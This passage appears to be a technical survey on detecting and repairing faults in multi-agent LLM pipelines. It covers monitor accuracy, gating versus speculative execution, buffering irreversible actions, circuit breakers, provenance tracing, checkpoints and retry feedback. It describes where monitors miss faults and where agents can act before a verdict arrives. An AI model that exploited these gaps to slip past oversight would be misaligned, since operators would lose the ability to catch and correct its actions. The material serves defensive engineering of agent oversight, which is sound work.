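In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey tested this arrangement on simulated measurements of agents' activity. Dubey first assumed a judge that would catch 90% of faults and flag 2% of healthy cases. With that judge, escalation achieved 82% of the detection that came from judging every step, with about 8% as many calls.

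Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 distinct prompts. It caught 54.8% of faults and flagged 5.2% of healthy cases. When these rates replaced the assumed ones, calls fell slightly, to 6%, but the share of detection recovered fell to 43%.

The fall is steep, probably because escalation gives the judge few chances to catch a fault. If a fault stays visible for four steps and the judge's errors are independent, the measured judge has a 96% chance of catching it by judging every step, but only 55% by judging once. For the assumed judge, the figures are almost 100% and 90%, so judging once reduces detection much less. Judging every step is still not a good alternative, because with a 5.2% false-alarm rate per step and independent errors, it would flag about two thirds of healthy 20-step runs.

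The measured judge would also be wrong in most of its alarms if faults were rare. Take 1,000 cases, of which 50 are faulty. The judge catches 27 of the 50 and flags 49 of the 950 healthy ones, so only 27 of its 76 alarms, or 36%, are right. In general,

*precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)*,

where *p* is the share of cases that are faulty, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate per case.

| Faulty cases | Alarms that are right, assumed judge | Alarms that are right, measured judge |
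|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 10% |
| 5% | 70% | 36% |
| 20% | 92% | 72% |

The measured figures are uncertain because the sample was small. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 2% to 13%, and that alone would put the 36% anywhere between 18% and 59%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model. But the assumed rates lay outside the measured intervals, so operators should test a judge on cases from their own pipeline before relying on it.

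Screening improves precision because it sends the judge a larger share of faulty cases. Suppose a fast monitor catches 80% of faults and flags 10% of healthy cases. If 5% of all cases are faulty, about 30% of those it passes on will be. The operator can then act only when the judge confirms the alarm, or act when either monitor raises one. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows:

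| Rule for acting | Recall | Healthy cases flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast monitor alone | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Judge alone | 55% | 5% | 36% |
| Fast monitor, confirmed by judge | 44% | 0.5% | 82% |
| Either monitor | 91% | 15% | 25% |

Requiring the judge to confirm alarms makes them far more trustworthy but cannot raise recall, since the judge can only cancel alarms. Confirmation suits disruptive responses, such as discarding an hour of work. When the response is minor, such as asking an agent to look up a figure again, it is better to act on an alarm from either the fast monitor or the judge.

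### When the call is worth its cost

Whether to call the judge depends on how likely a fault is and how much harm it would do. Let *p* now be the chance, given the fast monitor's score, that a particular case is faulty. Let *L* be the cost of missing the fault, *c* the cost of the call and *A* the cost of a false alarm. The call is worthwhile if

*prL > c + (1 − p)fA*.

The measured judge takes 4 seconds per call, and a false alarm wastes one 20-second step. If a missed fault means repeating three steps, *L* is 60 seconds, and the judge is worth calling only when a fault is more than 15% likely. For an email to investors, where a mistake would take half an hour to clear up, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Almost every such email should therefore go to the judge, while most internal handoffs need only the fast monitor.

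The same calculation applies to a person. If a fault would waste half an hour, an accountant who needs 15 minutes and catches 95% of faults is worth calling only when a fault is more likely than not. If it would waste ten hours, a chance of about 3% is enough. Both figures leave out false alarms and value the accountant's time the same as the pipeline's, so an operator would have to adjust them for wages.

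The right check also depends on the task. Ro and colleagues found that more expensive checks were not always more accurate, and that some made correct answers worse. They trained a small model to choose the check with the best balance of accuracy and cost for each task. This led to higher final accuracy at a lower checking cost than using one fixed kind of check for each task category.

### Combining monitors that miss different faults

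A second monitor helps most if it catches what the first one misses. In Dubey's tests, the judge caught all 21 cases in which an agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases with corrupted context. The fast behavioural monitor caught all of the corrupted cases in the same data. Requiring the judge to confirm alarms would have discarded about four fifths of the correct alarms about corruption. It would be better to let the fast monitor act alone on corrupted context, and to send the judge some of the steps the fast monitor passed so that the judge could catch goal drift.

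Monitors with similar inputs catch more of the same faults. Dubey compared an accumulating monitor with a memoryless one on 1,002 injected faults. Both caught 372, the accumulating monitor alone caught 273, the memoryless monitor alone caught 57, and neither caught the other 300. Adding the memoryless monitor to the accumulating one would raise detection from 64% to 70%. If their misses had been independent, detection would have reached about 80%.

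A learned combination of the two monitors ranked runs better on average than either one alone, because each did badly on at least one dataset. But on each of the eight datasets, the combination detected fewer faults than the better monitor for that dataset. It is therefore useful mainly when an operator doesn't know which monitor suits a pipeline, and an operator who does know may do better to use that monitor alone.

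A supercomputer can check a computation independently by running it twice and comparing the results, because a cosmic ray is very unlikely to cause the same error in both runs. *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with imperfect detectors. Two runs of one language model are less independent. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), a theoretical paper on software development by agents, treats an agent's repeated attempts as correlated because the model has the same blind spots each time. It also doesn't count detection as independent when the agent that made an error decides whether to check for it. A judge built on a different model, or a rule that checks against the accounts, is more likely to catch what the first monitor missed.

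Tests with planted faults can make a useful monitor look redundant. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents wrote simulations of factories. A gate that tested whether each simulation could be built and run caught none of the agents' silent errors. Eight checks on the simulated factory's behaviour caught about half of them, and flagged 10% of the valid simulations. The researchers also planted 45 defects in correct simulations. The behavioural checks caught 11, but all 11 also failed either the gate or a comparison with a correct reference model, so the behavioural checks would have seemed redundant if judged on the planted defects alone.

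## Making agents wait for the check, or letting them work ahead

While a judge spends 4 seconds checking the Researcher's output, the Analyst can wait or start work. Waiting slows down every run, including runs with no faults. Starting at once saves that time, but the Analyst may be building on a fault. The system can also let the Analyst start at once but hold back any action that would affect the outside world, such as sending an email, until the verdict is in.

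### Three arrangements and their timing

Suppose the judge checks all four outputs in the financial pipeline, and the system then emails the report to investors.

With a gate after every agent, no agent reads an output until the judge has passed it. Each step takes 24 seconds instead of 20, so the email goes out at 96 seconds instead of 80. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, describes a gate before every action. When the gate blocks an action, it returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes a different action from the same state.

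With a concurrent monitor, the agents never wait and the email goes out at 80 seconds. The verdict on the Reviewer's output arrives at 84 seconds, so if the Reviewer garbled a table, the investors already have it. Agents can also act too early in the middle of a run. If the Analyst messaged a colleague 2 seconds after starting, the message would go out at 22 seconds, before the verdict on the Researcher's figure arrived at 24 seconds.

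When agents work ahead, each one starts as soon as the previous one finishes, but the email waits until all four outputs have passed the check. The last verdict arrives at 84 seconds. This pipeline therefore needs a monitor that runs alongside the agents and one gate before the email. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a similar design for single agents, in which software copies every event to the monitor during the run and a gate holds the final reply. That gate cannot undo an earlier tool call, so agents that act during the run need more than one gate.

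For *n* agents that take *s* seconds each and a verdict latency of *v* seconds, the running times are:

- gates: *n(s + v)*
- concurrent monitor: *ns*
- working ahead: *ns + v*

The last formula assumes that several checks can run at once. If one checker checks the outputs one at a time, the last verdict cannot arrive before *s + nv*, and the run takes either that time or the formula's, whichever is longer. The table applies the formulas to the four-agent pipeline. The slow judge's latency is the 25.8 seconds that DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed per verdict in the AgentForesight tests.

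| Check | Gates | Working ahead, checks in parallel | Working ahead, one check at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 1 s | 84 s | 81 s | 81 s |
| Large judge, 4 s | 96 s | 84 s | 84 s |
| Slow judge, 25.8 s | 183 s | 106 s | 123 s |
| Accountant, 15 min | 61 min | 16 min | 60 min |

Working ahead saves 45 minutes if four accountants share the checks, but only one minute if a single accountant does them all, because that accountant is then the bottleneck.

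### What the system discards after an alarm

The number of later agents in a chain that have started work before the verdict on an output arrives is

*k = v/s, rounded up*,

as long as the checks run in parallel and the chain has that many agents left. A 4-second check leaves one agent working on unverified input, a 25.8-second check leaves two, and a 50-second check leaves three. This count includes the agent that is still working, so it can be one higher than the number of finished outputs. In a branching pipeline with three readers per output, the 25.8-second check leaves 3 + 9, or 12, agents on unverified input.

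After an alarm, the system has to discard the work of all these agents, even if some of it looks right. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to the steps of a single agent. Its reviewing model keeps the steps before the first bad one and drops everything after it, because each later step started from a mistaken premise.

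Discarding this work wastes computing, but the run still finishes sooner than with gates. Suppose the judge flags the $30 million figure, and the Researcher gets it right on the second attempt. The verdict arrives at 24 seconds either way. With gates, the Researcher starts again at once and the email goes out at 120 seconds. When the agents work ahead, the system first spends 2 seconds stopping the Analyst and clearing its work, but the email goes out at 110 seconds. If the judge flags 5% of outputs, working ahead discards an average of about 0.2 seconds of agent work per handoff and avoids a 4-second wait at every check except the last.

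### Copies, buffers and release in order

Working ahead is safe only if the system can throw away everything an agent did before the verdict. This takes three mechanisms.

The first is an isolated copy of the files and data the agent might change. Most systems use copy-on-write, which stores only the differences from the original, so making a copy can take a fraction of a second. After an alarm, the system deletes the copy, leaving the original untouched.

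Messages, payments and other outside effects need a buffer, because a copy of the company's files can't contain them. The system records what the agent wants to send and sends it only after the verdict. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes two systems that work this way. Cordon keeps a task's changes in a shadow copy and its outgoing effects in an outbox, then checks the combined result before releasing anything. Atomix waits to finalize an action until no earlier, conflicting work can still arrive.

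The system must also commit results (make them permanent) in the order the agents ran. If the check on the Writer's text finishes before the check on the Analyst's table, the text still has to wait, because an alarm on the table would invalidate it.

Buffering doesn't let an agent work ahead when its next step depends on the result of a buffered action. For example, an agent that books a truck may need the confirmation number to plan the route, but the number doesn't exist until the booking goes through. The agent then has to wait for the verdict, as it would at a gate.

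The idea of letting software work ahead of a check is older than language models. In *Parallelizing Security Checks on Commodity Hardware*, Nightingale, Peek and colleagues (2008) let a program continue speculatively while a security check on it ran on another processor core.

### Evidence that working ahead saves time

Sherlock, built by Ro and colleagues, applies this idea to checks on agents' outputs. It starts the next agents while a verifier is still working, and rolls back the affected agents if the verifier changes the output substantially. This cut running time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting for each check. In the four-agent example, working ahead during a 4-second check saves 12.5%, and the check would have to take about 37 seconds for the saving to reach 48.7%.

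Working ahead is useful in Sherlock because verifiers often leave the output unchanged. For instruction, coding and mathematics tasks, the verified output commonly matched the original in more than 60% to 80% of cases. For some verifiers on tasks that involved tools, the match rate was only 10% to 13%, so most of the early work might have to be discarded. Sherlock rolls back only when the similarity between the two versions falls below a threshold. That could be dangerous for financial figures, since changing a cost from $30 million to $40 million alters only one character.

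Three other systems, TomasuLLM, AOSpec and SpecMem, speculate on tool calls or their results. None of them speculates on a monitor's verdict, so applying their findings to monitoring is an inference.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, use isolated copies and ordered commits to speed up coding agents, which can wait minutes for a test to finish. While one tool runs, a small model predicts the agent's next call, and the system runs that call early in a copy. It releases the result only if four conditions hold:

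- The agent then requests exactly that call.
- The files and other inputs the call used have not changed.
- The recorded result is intact.
- Its effects can still be applied to the current state.

Otherwise, the system discards the copy and runs the call normally. On three coding benchmarks, agents were 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast.

Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 records of these checks and found no false accepts, meaning results that the system released even though normal execution would have produced something different. They put the true rate below 0.075% with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, a run with 1,000 checks would have about a 53% chance of at least one false accept, and some runs in their tests contained thousands of tool calls. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that changed after the early call had read it, and none led to a false accept. The checks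 establish only that an early result matches the normal one, so if the accounts tool returned the wrong year's costs, TomasuLLM would deliver the same wrong costs sooner.

*AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It reuses an early call only if the agent requests the same action from an identical starting state, and it discards copies with an out-of-date starting state. It also predicts what slow tools will return so that the agent can carry on provisionally. This system reduced total time by 11.8% when the agent's model took 20 milliseconds per token and by 32.5% at 1 millisecond. The reduction was larger with the faster model because waiting for tools took up more of the run. Chen and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded runs, so live agents might gain more or less.

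In their data, the 17% of tool calls that lasted at least a second accounted for 97% of all tool time, so working ahead is worth the trouble mainly during slow calls. If check times are similarly uneven, a pipeline could make agents wait for rule checks that take milliseconds and let them work ahead only during slow checks.

A monitor's verdict is easier to predict than a tool call. If the monitor flags 5% of outputs, a system that always assumes a "healthy" verdict would be right 95% of the time. TomasuLLM could use 42% of its early tool calls, and Yu and colleagues estimate that it would break even at about 20%.

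Overhead can cancel the time saved by working ahead. In TomasuLLM, preparing, tracking and committing an early call typically takes 1 to 3 seconds if the call only reads, and 8 to 12 seconds if it needs a private copy of the data. With similar overheads and a 4-second judge, working ahead would save 1 to 3 seconds per handoff for read-only calls, but would be slower than a gate for calls that need a copy. The financial pipeline would avoid most of this overhead, because its agents mainly pass text to one another, which the system can discard without copying anything else.

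### Which actions can run early

*SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts tool calls from a user's past requests and labels each tool as safe or unsafe to run before verification. A tool is safe if it only reads, or if the system can buffer or compensate for its effects. The system may predict a call to any other tool but must not run it until verification confirms it, because even a confident prediction is not a good enough reason to run an irreversible action early.

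They compared three policies in simulated streams of 400 calls, of which about 45% involved unsafe tools:

| Policy | Wrong irreversible actions | Harmless early runs |
|---|---|---|
| Run every predicted call early | 124 | 255 |
| Run unsafe tools early only if confidence is high | 40 | 244 |
| Never run unsafe tools early | 0 | 214 |

The zero follows from the rule itself, so the more useful result is that about 41 correct calls per stream had to wait for verification. Confidence was a poor guide to whether a prediction was correct, because an outdated request can look almost identical to the current one. In replays of real model outputs, some wrong predictions had a similarity score of 0.9995 out of 1. The rule also depends on correct labels, so a developer who marks a payment tool as safe would lose the protection.

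Wang and colleagues apply a similar rule to reviews by a stronger model. A small model does the work and runs read-only calls freely, but it stops before the first action that would change anything. A large model then reviews the steps since the last stop. On airline customer-service tasks, the results were as follows:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 80.0% | 70 s |
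| Small model, reviewed by large model | 86.0% | 126 s |
| Large model alone | 86.0% | 305 s |

For monitoring, the comparison with the small model is more relevant than the saving over the large model, which Wang and colleagues emphasise. The reviews added 56 seconds and raised the success rate by 6 percentage points, or about 9 of 150 runs. On a larger set of retail tasks, they added 42 seconds and raised the rate by 7 points.

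To protect a pipeline, the rule should also trigger a review at a handoff, even when no agent has changed anything outside the run. As it stands, if the small model takes six read-only steps in a row, the system adds them to the record without a review. The Researcher's misread figure could enter the record this way and reach the Analyst before any action triggered a review.

### Trying an action on a copy of the records

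Some checks are so fast that agents have no reason to work ahead. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents one called Sentinel, for actions that look reasonable but break a company rule. In one of the paper's cases, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder has an ordinary name but contains pay guidance that only human resources and managers may read, and nothing the agent can see reveals this.

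Sentinel has a map of the company's people, documents and projects, with the permissions attached to each. It applies the proposed action to a copy of this map and tests the result against seven rules, such as that every recipient must still be active and allowed to receive the information. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. A check takes less than a millisecond on a map with about 100 entries, and the time depends on the size of the action, not the map.

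Wu and Gong tested Sentinel on about 600 runs by five models. It classified 93.0% of them correctly, compared with 68.8% for a simple filter that checked only the visible content. Their counts imply that Sentinel caught 88% of the violations and the filter 40%, while each wrongly flagged about 2% of the safe runs. But Sentinel had a complete map, and its seven rules covered every type of violation in the test. In a real company, a map that still lists a former employee as active would lead to wrong verdicts. Sentinel tests whether an action is permitted, so it could stop the financial report from going to the wrong investor but would not detect the wrong costs.

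### When a verdict goes out of date

A verdict can be out of date by the time the action takes effect, because the situation can change after the check. Suppose the judge compares the report with the company's ledger and passes it at 84 seconds, but the email then waits in a queue until 90. If an accountant corrects the ledger at 87 seconds, the system sends a report that would no longer pass.

A system can guard against this by checking again when the agent acts. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested several such guards with 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. They changed the data between the agent's read and its write. Some changes made the operation unsafe, while others, such as a new audit log entry, did not matter.

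| Guard | When it blocks the action | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| Version | The record in question has changed | 80% |
| Condition | A listed condition for the action no longer holds | 0% |

All three guards stopped every unsafe write that involved a listed condition. The version guard's 80% rate of needless stops depends on the test's design, because that guard blocks every change to the record and four fifths of the harmless changes were changes to the record. A pipeline whose records rarely change would have fewer needless stops.

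The condition guard is the most precise, but it covers only the conditions its developer listed. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that were not on the list, such as a new job that needed the file an agent was about to delete. The condition guard let all five through, while the global and version guards each stopped three.

The same trade-off affects systems that work ahead. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, a cautious rule that discarded pending test runs after any file change cut running time to 85% of normal, while their more selective rule cut it to 58%.

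The risk grows with the time between the check and the action. Zheng and colleagues let other programs change the data at random moments. When the check ran a fraction of a millisecond before the write, at most 0.2% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. With a 0.3-second pause and no second check, up to 66% did, in a setting where 16 programs each made about 20 changes a second. Few pipelines have data that change that often, but a judge that takes 4 seconds leaves a gap about 13 times as long. A condition guard took a median of 0.19 milliseconds in the main test, so running one after the judge would add almost no delay.

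The guard also has to run as part of the write. When one system checked the agent's permission and another carried out the write, 9.1% of writes in the main test were unsafe, because someone could revoke the permission between the check and the write. The guard should not rely on the agent to report which version of a record it read. Some small models gave the wrong version number, which let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. When the software tracked the version itself, no unsafe writes got through.

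The explanation an agent receives after a block affects what it does next. Small models retried the unsafe action after 48% of blocks when told only that the record's version had changed, but after only 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and gave the current value.

### Monitors that read while they reason

A concurrent monitor must also keep up with the run. A language model normally reads its input, reasons and then answers, so new events pile up while it reasons. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) avoid this by running several copies of a model that share memory. One copy scans each new piece of a log for anything important, while another reasons about what the first has found.

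They tested this arrangement on 34 tasks in which a monitor had to find problems such as memory leaks in the logs of running software:

| Method | Correct answers | Share of log read before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log, then answer | 61.8% | 100% |
| Read and reason in turn, may answer early | 47.1% | 59% |
| Read and reason at the same time | 55.9% | 55% |

The asynchronous monitor answered after reading about half of the log and was correct on 19 of 34 tasks, compared with 21 for the monitor that read the whole log. With so few tasks, that difference could easily be chance. The asynchronous monitor also needed fewer than half as many rounds of computation.

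Without a paragraph telling it to consider only resource problems and limit its reasoning, the model spent too long on unrelated issues and fell behind the log, and its accuracy dropped below 10%. The logs came from ordinary software, so the test does not show how well such a monitor would follow other agents. Yakushev and colleagues also warn that an agent in an asynchronous system may take a harmful action before a slower monitor can intervene. A faster monitor shortens the time in which this can happen, but only a gate or a buffer eliminates it.

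### Deciding which actions must wait

Partnership on AI uses three factors to judge how much monitoring an agent needs, and the same factors can help decide which actions must wait for a verdict.

Stakes are high when an agent handles sensitive personal or financial data, could create legal liability, or can alter critical systems. They are low when it schedules meetings or summarises text. Messages, transfers and deletions count as irreversible, while work in a test environment is reversible. Actions through another company's software fall in between, because reversal depends on that company's terms. For example, a booking may be refundable only until midnight.

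Applied to the financial pipeline, the first two factors suggest these arrangements:

| Action | If it turns out to be wrong | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The Analyst calculates with unverified figures | The system discards the table | Work ahead |
| The Writer saves a draft in a shared folder | Other people may read it | Work ahead in a private copy |
| An agent stores the profit margin for use in later runs | The fault spreads to other reports | Buffer until the verdict |
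| The system emails the report to investors | Nobody can recall it | Gate, with a final check of the conditions |

Some read-only actions also need to wait for the check. A web search changes nothing in the company's records, but if the query contains unpublished figures, nobody can withdraw it from the search provider. Restoring an earlier state may still fix a wrong database entry, but it does not undo a disclosure.

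Developers can label every tool in advance, as Song and colleagues do, if the set of tools is fixed, but an agent that selects and combines tools on its own may find one that nobody has labelled. The safer default is to treat an unlabelled tool as irreversible until someone has examined it and marked it as safe. Until then, the agent has to wait for the check each time it calls the tool, which adds 4 seconds per call with the large judge.

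## Containing and repairing a fault after the alarm

An alarm stops a fault from spreading only if something acts on it, and a poor response can leave the fault in place. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined what followed the error in 95 failed runs. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of them, and 34 had some response, usually a retry or a new plan. No response completely removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any runs that a good response saved.

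The same paper uses a simple model, with assumed rather than measured rates, to show how much the response matters. At each step, a healthy run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If nothing removes errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each error has a 25% chance per step of being found and removed, about 60% survive.

A full response stops the handoffs, traces every output that depends on the fault, discards those outputs, returns to a clean checkpoint and reruns the work from there. Stopping comes first because it needs no diagnosis and is easy to reverse. If the alarm is false, the system releases the outputs it held, and the only loss is the delay. Discarding work can wait until a slower monitor has confirmed the alarm.

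### Circuit breakers

Stopping one run is not enough if the same agent or tool keeps failing in every run. A circuit breaker is software that sits in front of a component and cuts it off after repeated failures. Microsoft's *circuit breaker* guidance describes three states:

- **Closed:** requests pass through while the breaker counts recent failures. Too many within a set period open it.
- **Open:** the breaker refuses all requests until a timer runs out.
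- **Half-open:** the breaker lets test requests through. In the version in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, a set number of successes in a row closes it, and a single failure opens it again.

*HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for agents that run at the same time, opens its circuit breaker when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed. After 10 seconds, it allows one test request. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) gives every tool its own breaker, so agents can use a different tool while one is down.

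A breaker can respond to silent failures only by counting a monitor's alarms, some of which will be false. Suppose the monitor catches 75% of faults and flags 5% of healthy outputs. One agent is healthy, and another has started to get 30% of its outputs wrong, so the monitor flags 26% of that agent's work. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that a batch of 20 outputs trips the breaker is:

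| Alarms needed to trip | Healthy agent | Faulty agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 64% | 99.8% |
| 3 of 20 | 8% | 92% |
| 5 of 20 | 0.3% | 62% |
| 10 of 20 | Almost 0% | 2% |

*HiveMind*'s threshold of one half suits a crashed service, where nearly every request fails, but it would almost never cut off this faulty agent. Tripping at the first alarm would repeatedly cut off the healthy agent, and each false trip stops every run that uses it. A threshold between three and five is a better compromise.

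The half-open test has a similar problem. The faulty agent would pass a single test 74% of the time. Requiring ten clean outputs in a row would reduce that to 5%, but the healthy agent would then pass only 60% of the time. Because no setting avoids both errors, operators need a manual override. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommends giving administrators a way to force a breaker open or closed.

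### Tracing contaminated outputs

A fault often begins before the output that triggers the alarm. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in failed banking tasks, the first wrong or missing action came a median of four required steps before the failure, and up to 26. The system therefore has to trace the fault back to its source, then forwards to everything that used the faulty output.

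Both directions require a provenance record, which is a log of the inputs behind each output. A text search for the wrong cost figure would miss the Analyst's 40% margin, which depends on that figure but doesn't contain it.

*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps these records as agents work. For each step, it logs which pieces of data the step read and whether each piece supplied content or determined what ran next. When a piece of data changes, the system marks every step that read it, then every step that used the output of a marked step, and so on. It cancels marked steps that are still running, holds back those that haven't started, and repeats finished ones that are still needed. All other steps continue or keep their results.

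In one set of tests, this approach needed 56% fewer model calls than starting over and 44% fewer than redoing everything after the first affected step. But its median running time was only 6% shorter than that of the second alternative, because skipping a step shortens a run only if later steps were waiting for it.

Qi and colleagues designed the system for users who change their instructions during a run, but a corrected figure could trigger the same process. The system would save little work in the financial pipeline, where every later agent depends on the Researcher. It also needs detailed records. If the log shows only that the Analyst received the Researcher's whole message, the system has to treat all the Analyst's work as affected. In all 48 tests without detailed records, the system did no better than a full restart.

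Discarding affected outputs is safer than leaving them in place with a warning label, which had little effect in Gong and colleagues' tests. The system also has to clear copies of the fault from agents' contexts and from any memory that later runs will use.

### Finding a clean checkpoint

A checkpoint has to capture an agent's context and its files at the same moment. If the system restored only the files, the agent would carry on as though its deleted work still existed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves both together each time the model makes a decision. *Belayer* (2026), a recovery system for training agents, also saves the state of running programs.

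A checkpoint saved after an undetected fault is useless for repair because it contains the fault. If the system saved the financial run at 20 seconds and later restored it, the Analyst would receive the same $30 million again. The detection delay therefore determines how many old checkpoints the system must keep. If it saves every *T* seconds and every alarm comes within Δ seconds of the fault, the number is

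*k = (Δ/T, rounded up) + 1*.

When the delay is no longer than the interval between saves, two checkpoints are enough, as *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) also notes. For saves every 20 seconds, the delays from the running example give these numbers:

| How the fault comes to light | Detection delay | Checkpoints that may contain it | Checkpoints to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, at the first handoff | 9 s | 1 | 2 |
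| Judge, after the Writer | 49 s | 3 | 4 |
| Accountant | 905 s | 46 | 47 |

The last row assumes a longer pipeline that is still running when the accountant finishes.

The average delay is a poor guide to how many checkpoints to keep, because some alarms come much later than average. For delays that follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, Aupy and colleagues give an upper limit on the chance that a detected fault is older than every saved copy:

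*P ≤ e^(−(k − 1)T/μ)*.

If the alarm comes an average of 60 seconds after the fault and the pipeline saves every 20 seconds, keeping four checkpoints leaves a risk of up to 37% that all of them were saved after the fault. Keeping that risk below 1% takes 15 checkpoints, which need little storage for text but could need a lot for large sets of files. Aupy and colleagues proved that, with unlimited storage and exponentially distributed faults and detection delays, the best interval between saves does not depend on the average delay.

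The system must also work out which checkpoint is clean. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) describes a method for supercomputers that tries older and older checkpoints until the program recovers. A binary search would find the last clean one among 47 in at most six checks. However, the search works only if the monitor can recognise the fault in every form it has taken. A good provenance record makes the search unnecessary by showing when the fault entered.

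Even restoring a clean checkpoint may not stop the failure from recurring. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In another 56, it estimates that the agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop. A language model made these judgements from the logs, and nobody reran the tasks to test them.

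### What to tell the agent before it tries again

An agent that restarts from the same state can repeat its mistake, so the system should give the agent some information about what went wrong. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey tested how much information to give, using 55 runs with wrong results that deterministic checks had flagged, for example because a total did not match the tool results. The system returned each run to the last step that had gathered facts, and the agent continued from there. Dubey repeated every method three times.

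| What the agent received | Runs recovered | p-value against a simple retry |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (simple retry) | 16% | – |
| Which check had failed | 45% | 0.0005 |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% | 0.035 |
| The check's finding, with values | 36% | 0.019 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 |
| An adaptive method | 21% | 0.61 |

The simple retry measures how many runs recover by luck. Dubey compared five methods with it, so a p-value has to be below 0.01 to count as strong evidence. Only naming the failed check meets that standard. Across all 120 runs, including those that were already correct, this method raised task success from 52% to 73% while adding about one model call per run.

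The repair step recovered 25 runs and broke none, because the checks had not flagged any correct runs. A monitor with more false alarms would also send correct runs back to be redone, and some might come out wrong the second time.

Giving the agent a value did not help more than naming the check. It recovered 36% of runs, compared with 45% for naming the check, though the difference may be due to chance. Of the 55 messages with values, 26 contained the correct total. The benefit of naming the check clearly doesn't depend on giving the agent the answer. Telling the agent to use its calculator worked no better than chance, although most of the errors were in arithmetic.

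Retrying does not fix a broken tool, because the agent gets the same bad result again. In 25 further runs with five types of injected fault, retrying fixed only drift from the goal, and did so in four of five cases. For broken tools and loops, the system could only stop the run and escalate. It ended all five loops at step 10, compared with step 30 without a circuit breaker.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, found much less benefit in telling agents about their errors. They restored 129 situations in which an agent had just made a real mistake, such as changing the wrong customer's settings, and had 12 models continue from there. The models corrected about 2% of the errors without help. Telling the models that an error had occurred, or exactly which action was wrong, left the rate at about 2%, while giving them a repair plan raised it to 11%. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol,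 corrected the error and properly finished the task in 16% of cases without help and 27% with a plan.

The lack of a rollback probably explains part of the difference. Dubey's system had already removed the wrong work, so the agent only had to redo it. The agents in *SecondChance* had to undo changes to live records themselves, and 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix. Even among the 57 errors with a known fix, there were 12 that no model fixed at any level of help. Where possible, software should therefore undo the wrong work before the agent tries again.

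A rollback can also erase useful lessons. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates information specific to the abandoned attempt from knowledge the next attempt can use. In Zhuang and colleagues' method, the agent writes a short summary of what failed, then rolls back. On 82 engineering tasks, this worked better than continuing from the faulty state or starting over with notes. However, the summary can reintroduce the fault if the agent records an error, such as "costs are $30 million", as a lesson.

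### Repair during the run and after it

*COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) repairs errors while the pipeline is still running. The system saves each monitored agent's input and instructions before the agent starts, and a concurrent monitor then reviews the output. If the monitor flags the output as wrong with high confidence, the system restores the saved input and runs the agent again. The new prompt includes the rejected output, the monitor's diagnosis and instructions for correcting the error. The system allows only one correction per error, so that the agent and the monitor cannot keep reversing each other.

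With small models from 2024 and 2025, COCO raised the average score on four sets of tasks from 69.9% to 74.4%. On difficult arithmetic problems, it added no measurable delay when the monitor and agents used different models (an average of 15.0 seconds, compared with 15.6 without COCO), but the average rose to 22.7 seconds when they used the same model.

Some of COCO's gain only made up for the pipeline performing worse than its model alone. On the arithmetic problems, the agents' model scored 68.1% alone and 64.0% in a pipeline without COCO. COCO raised the pipeline's score to 69.9%, less than two points above the model alone. A test of COCO's components also suggests that showing an agent its failed output can make results worse. When the agents did not reason step by step, adding this feedback lowered the average score from 69.0% to 68.3%, although a difference that small could be noise.

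COCO's main weakness for containment is that the original pipeline keeps running while the faulty agent retries. Liang and colleagues describe this as wasted computation, but it could also do harm, because an agent on the abandoned path could still send a message. To prevent this, COCO would need to stop the old path before starting the retry.

AgentTether starts only after a run has failed. It builds a graph of the run's decisions and the information that flowed between them, and uses this graph to locate the likely cause. A language model turns the result into guidance for the next attempt. During that attempt, a monitor adds reminders if the agent strays from the guidance. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 123 failed customer-service tasks, 83 of them in banking, with up to three new attempts at each:

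| Method | All tasks repaired | Banking tasks repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 43% | 27% |
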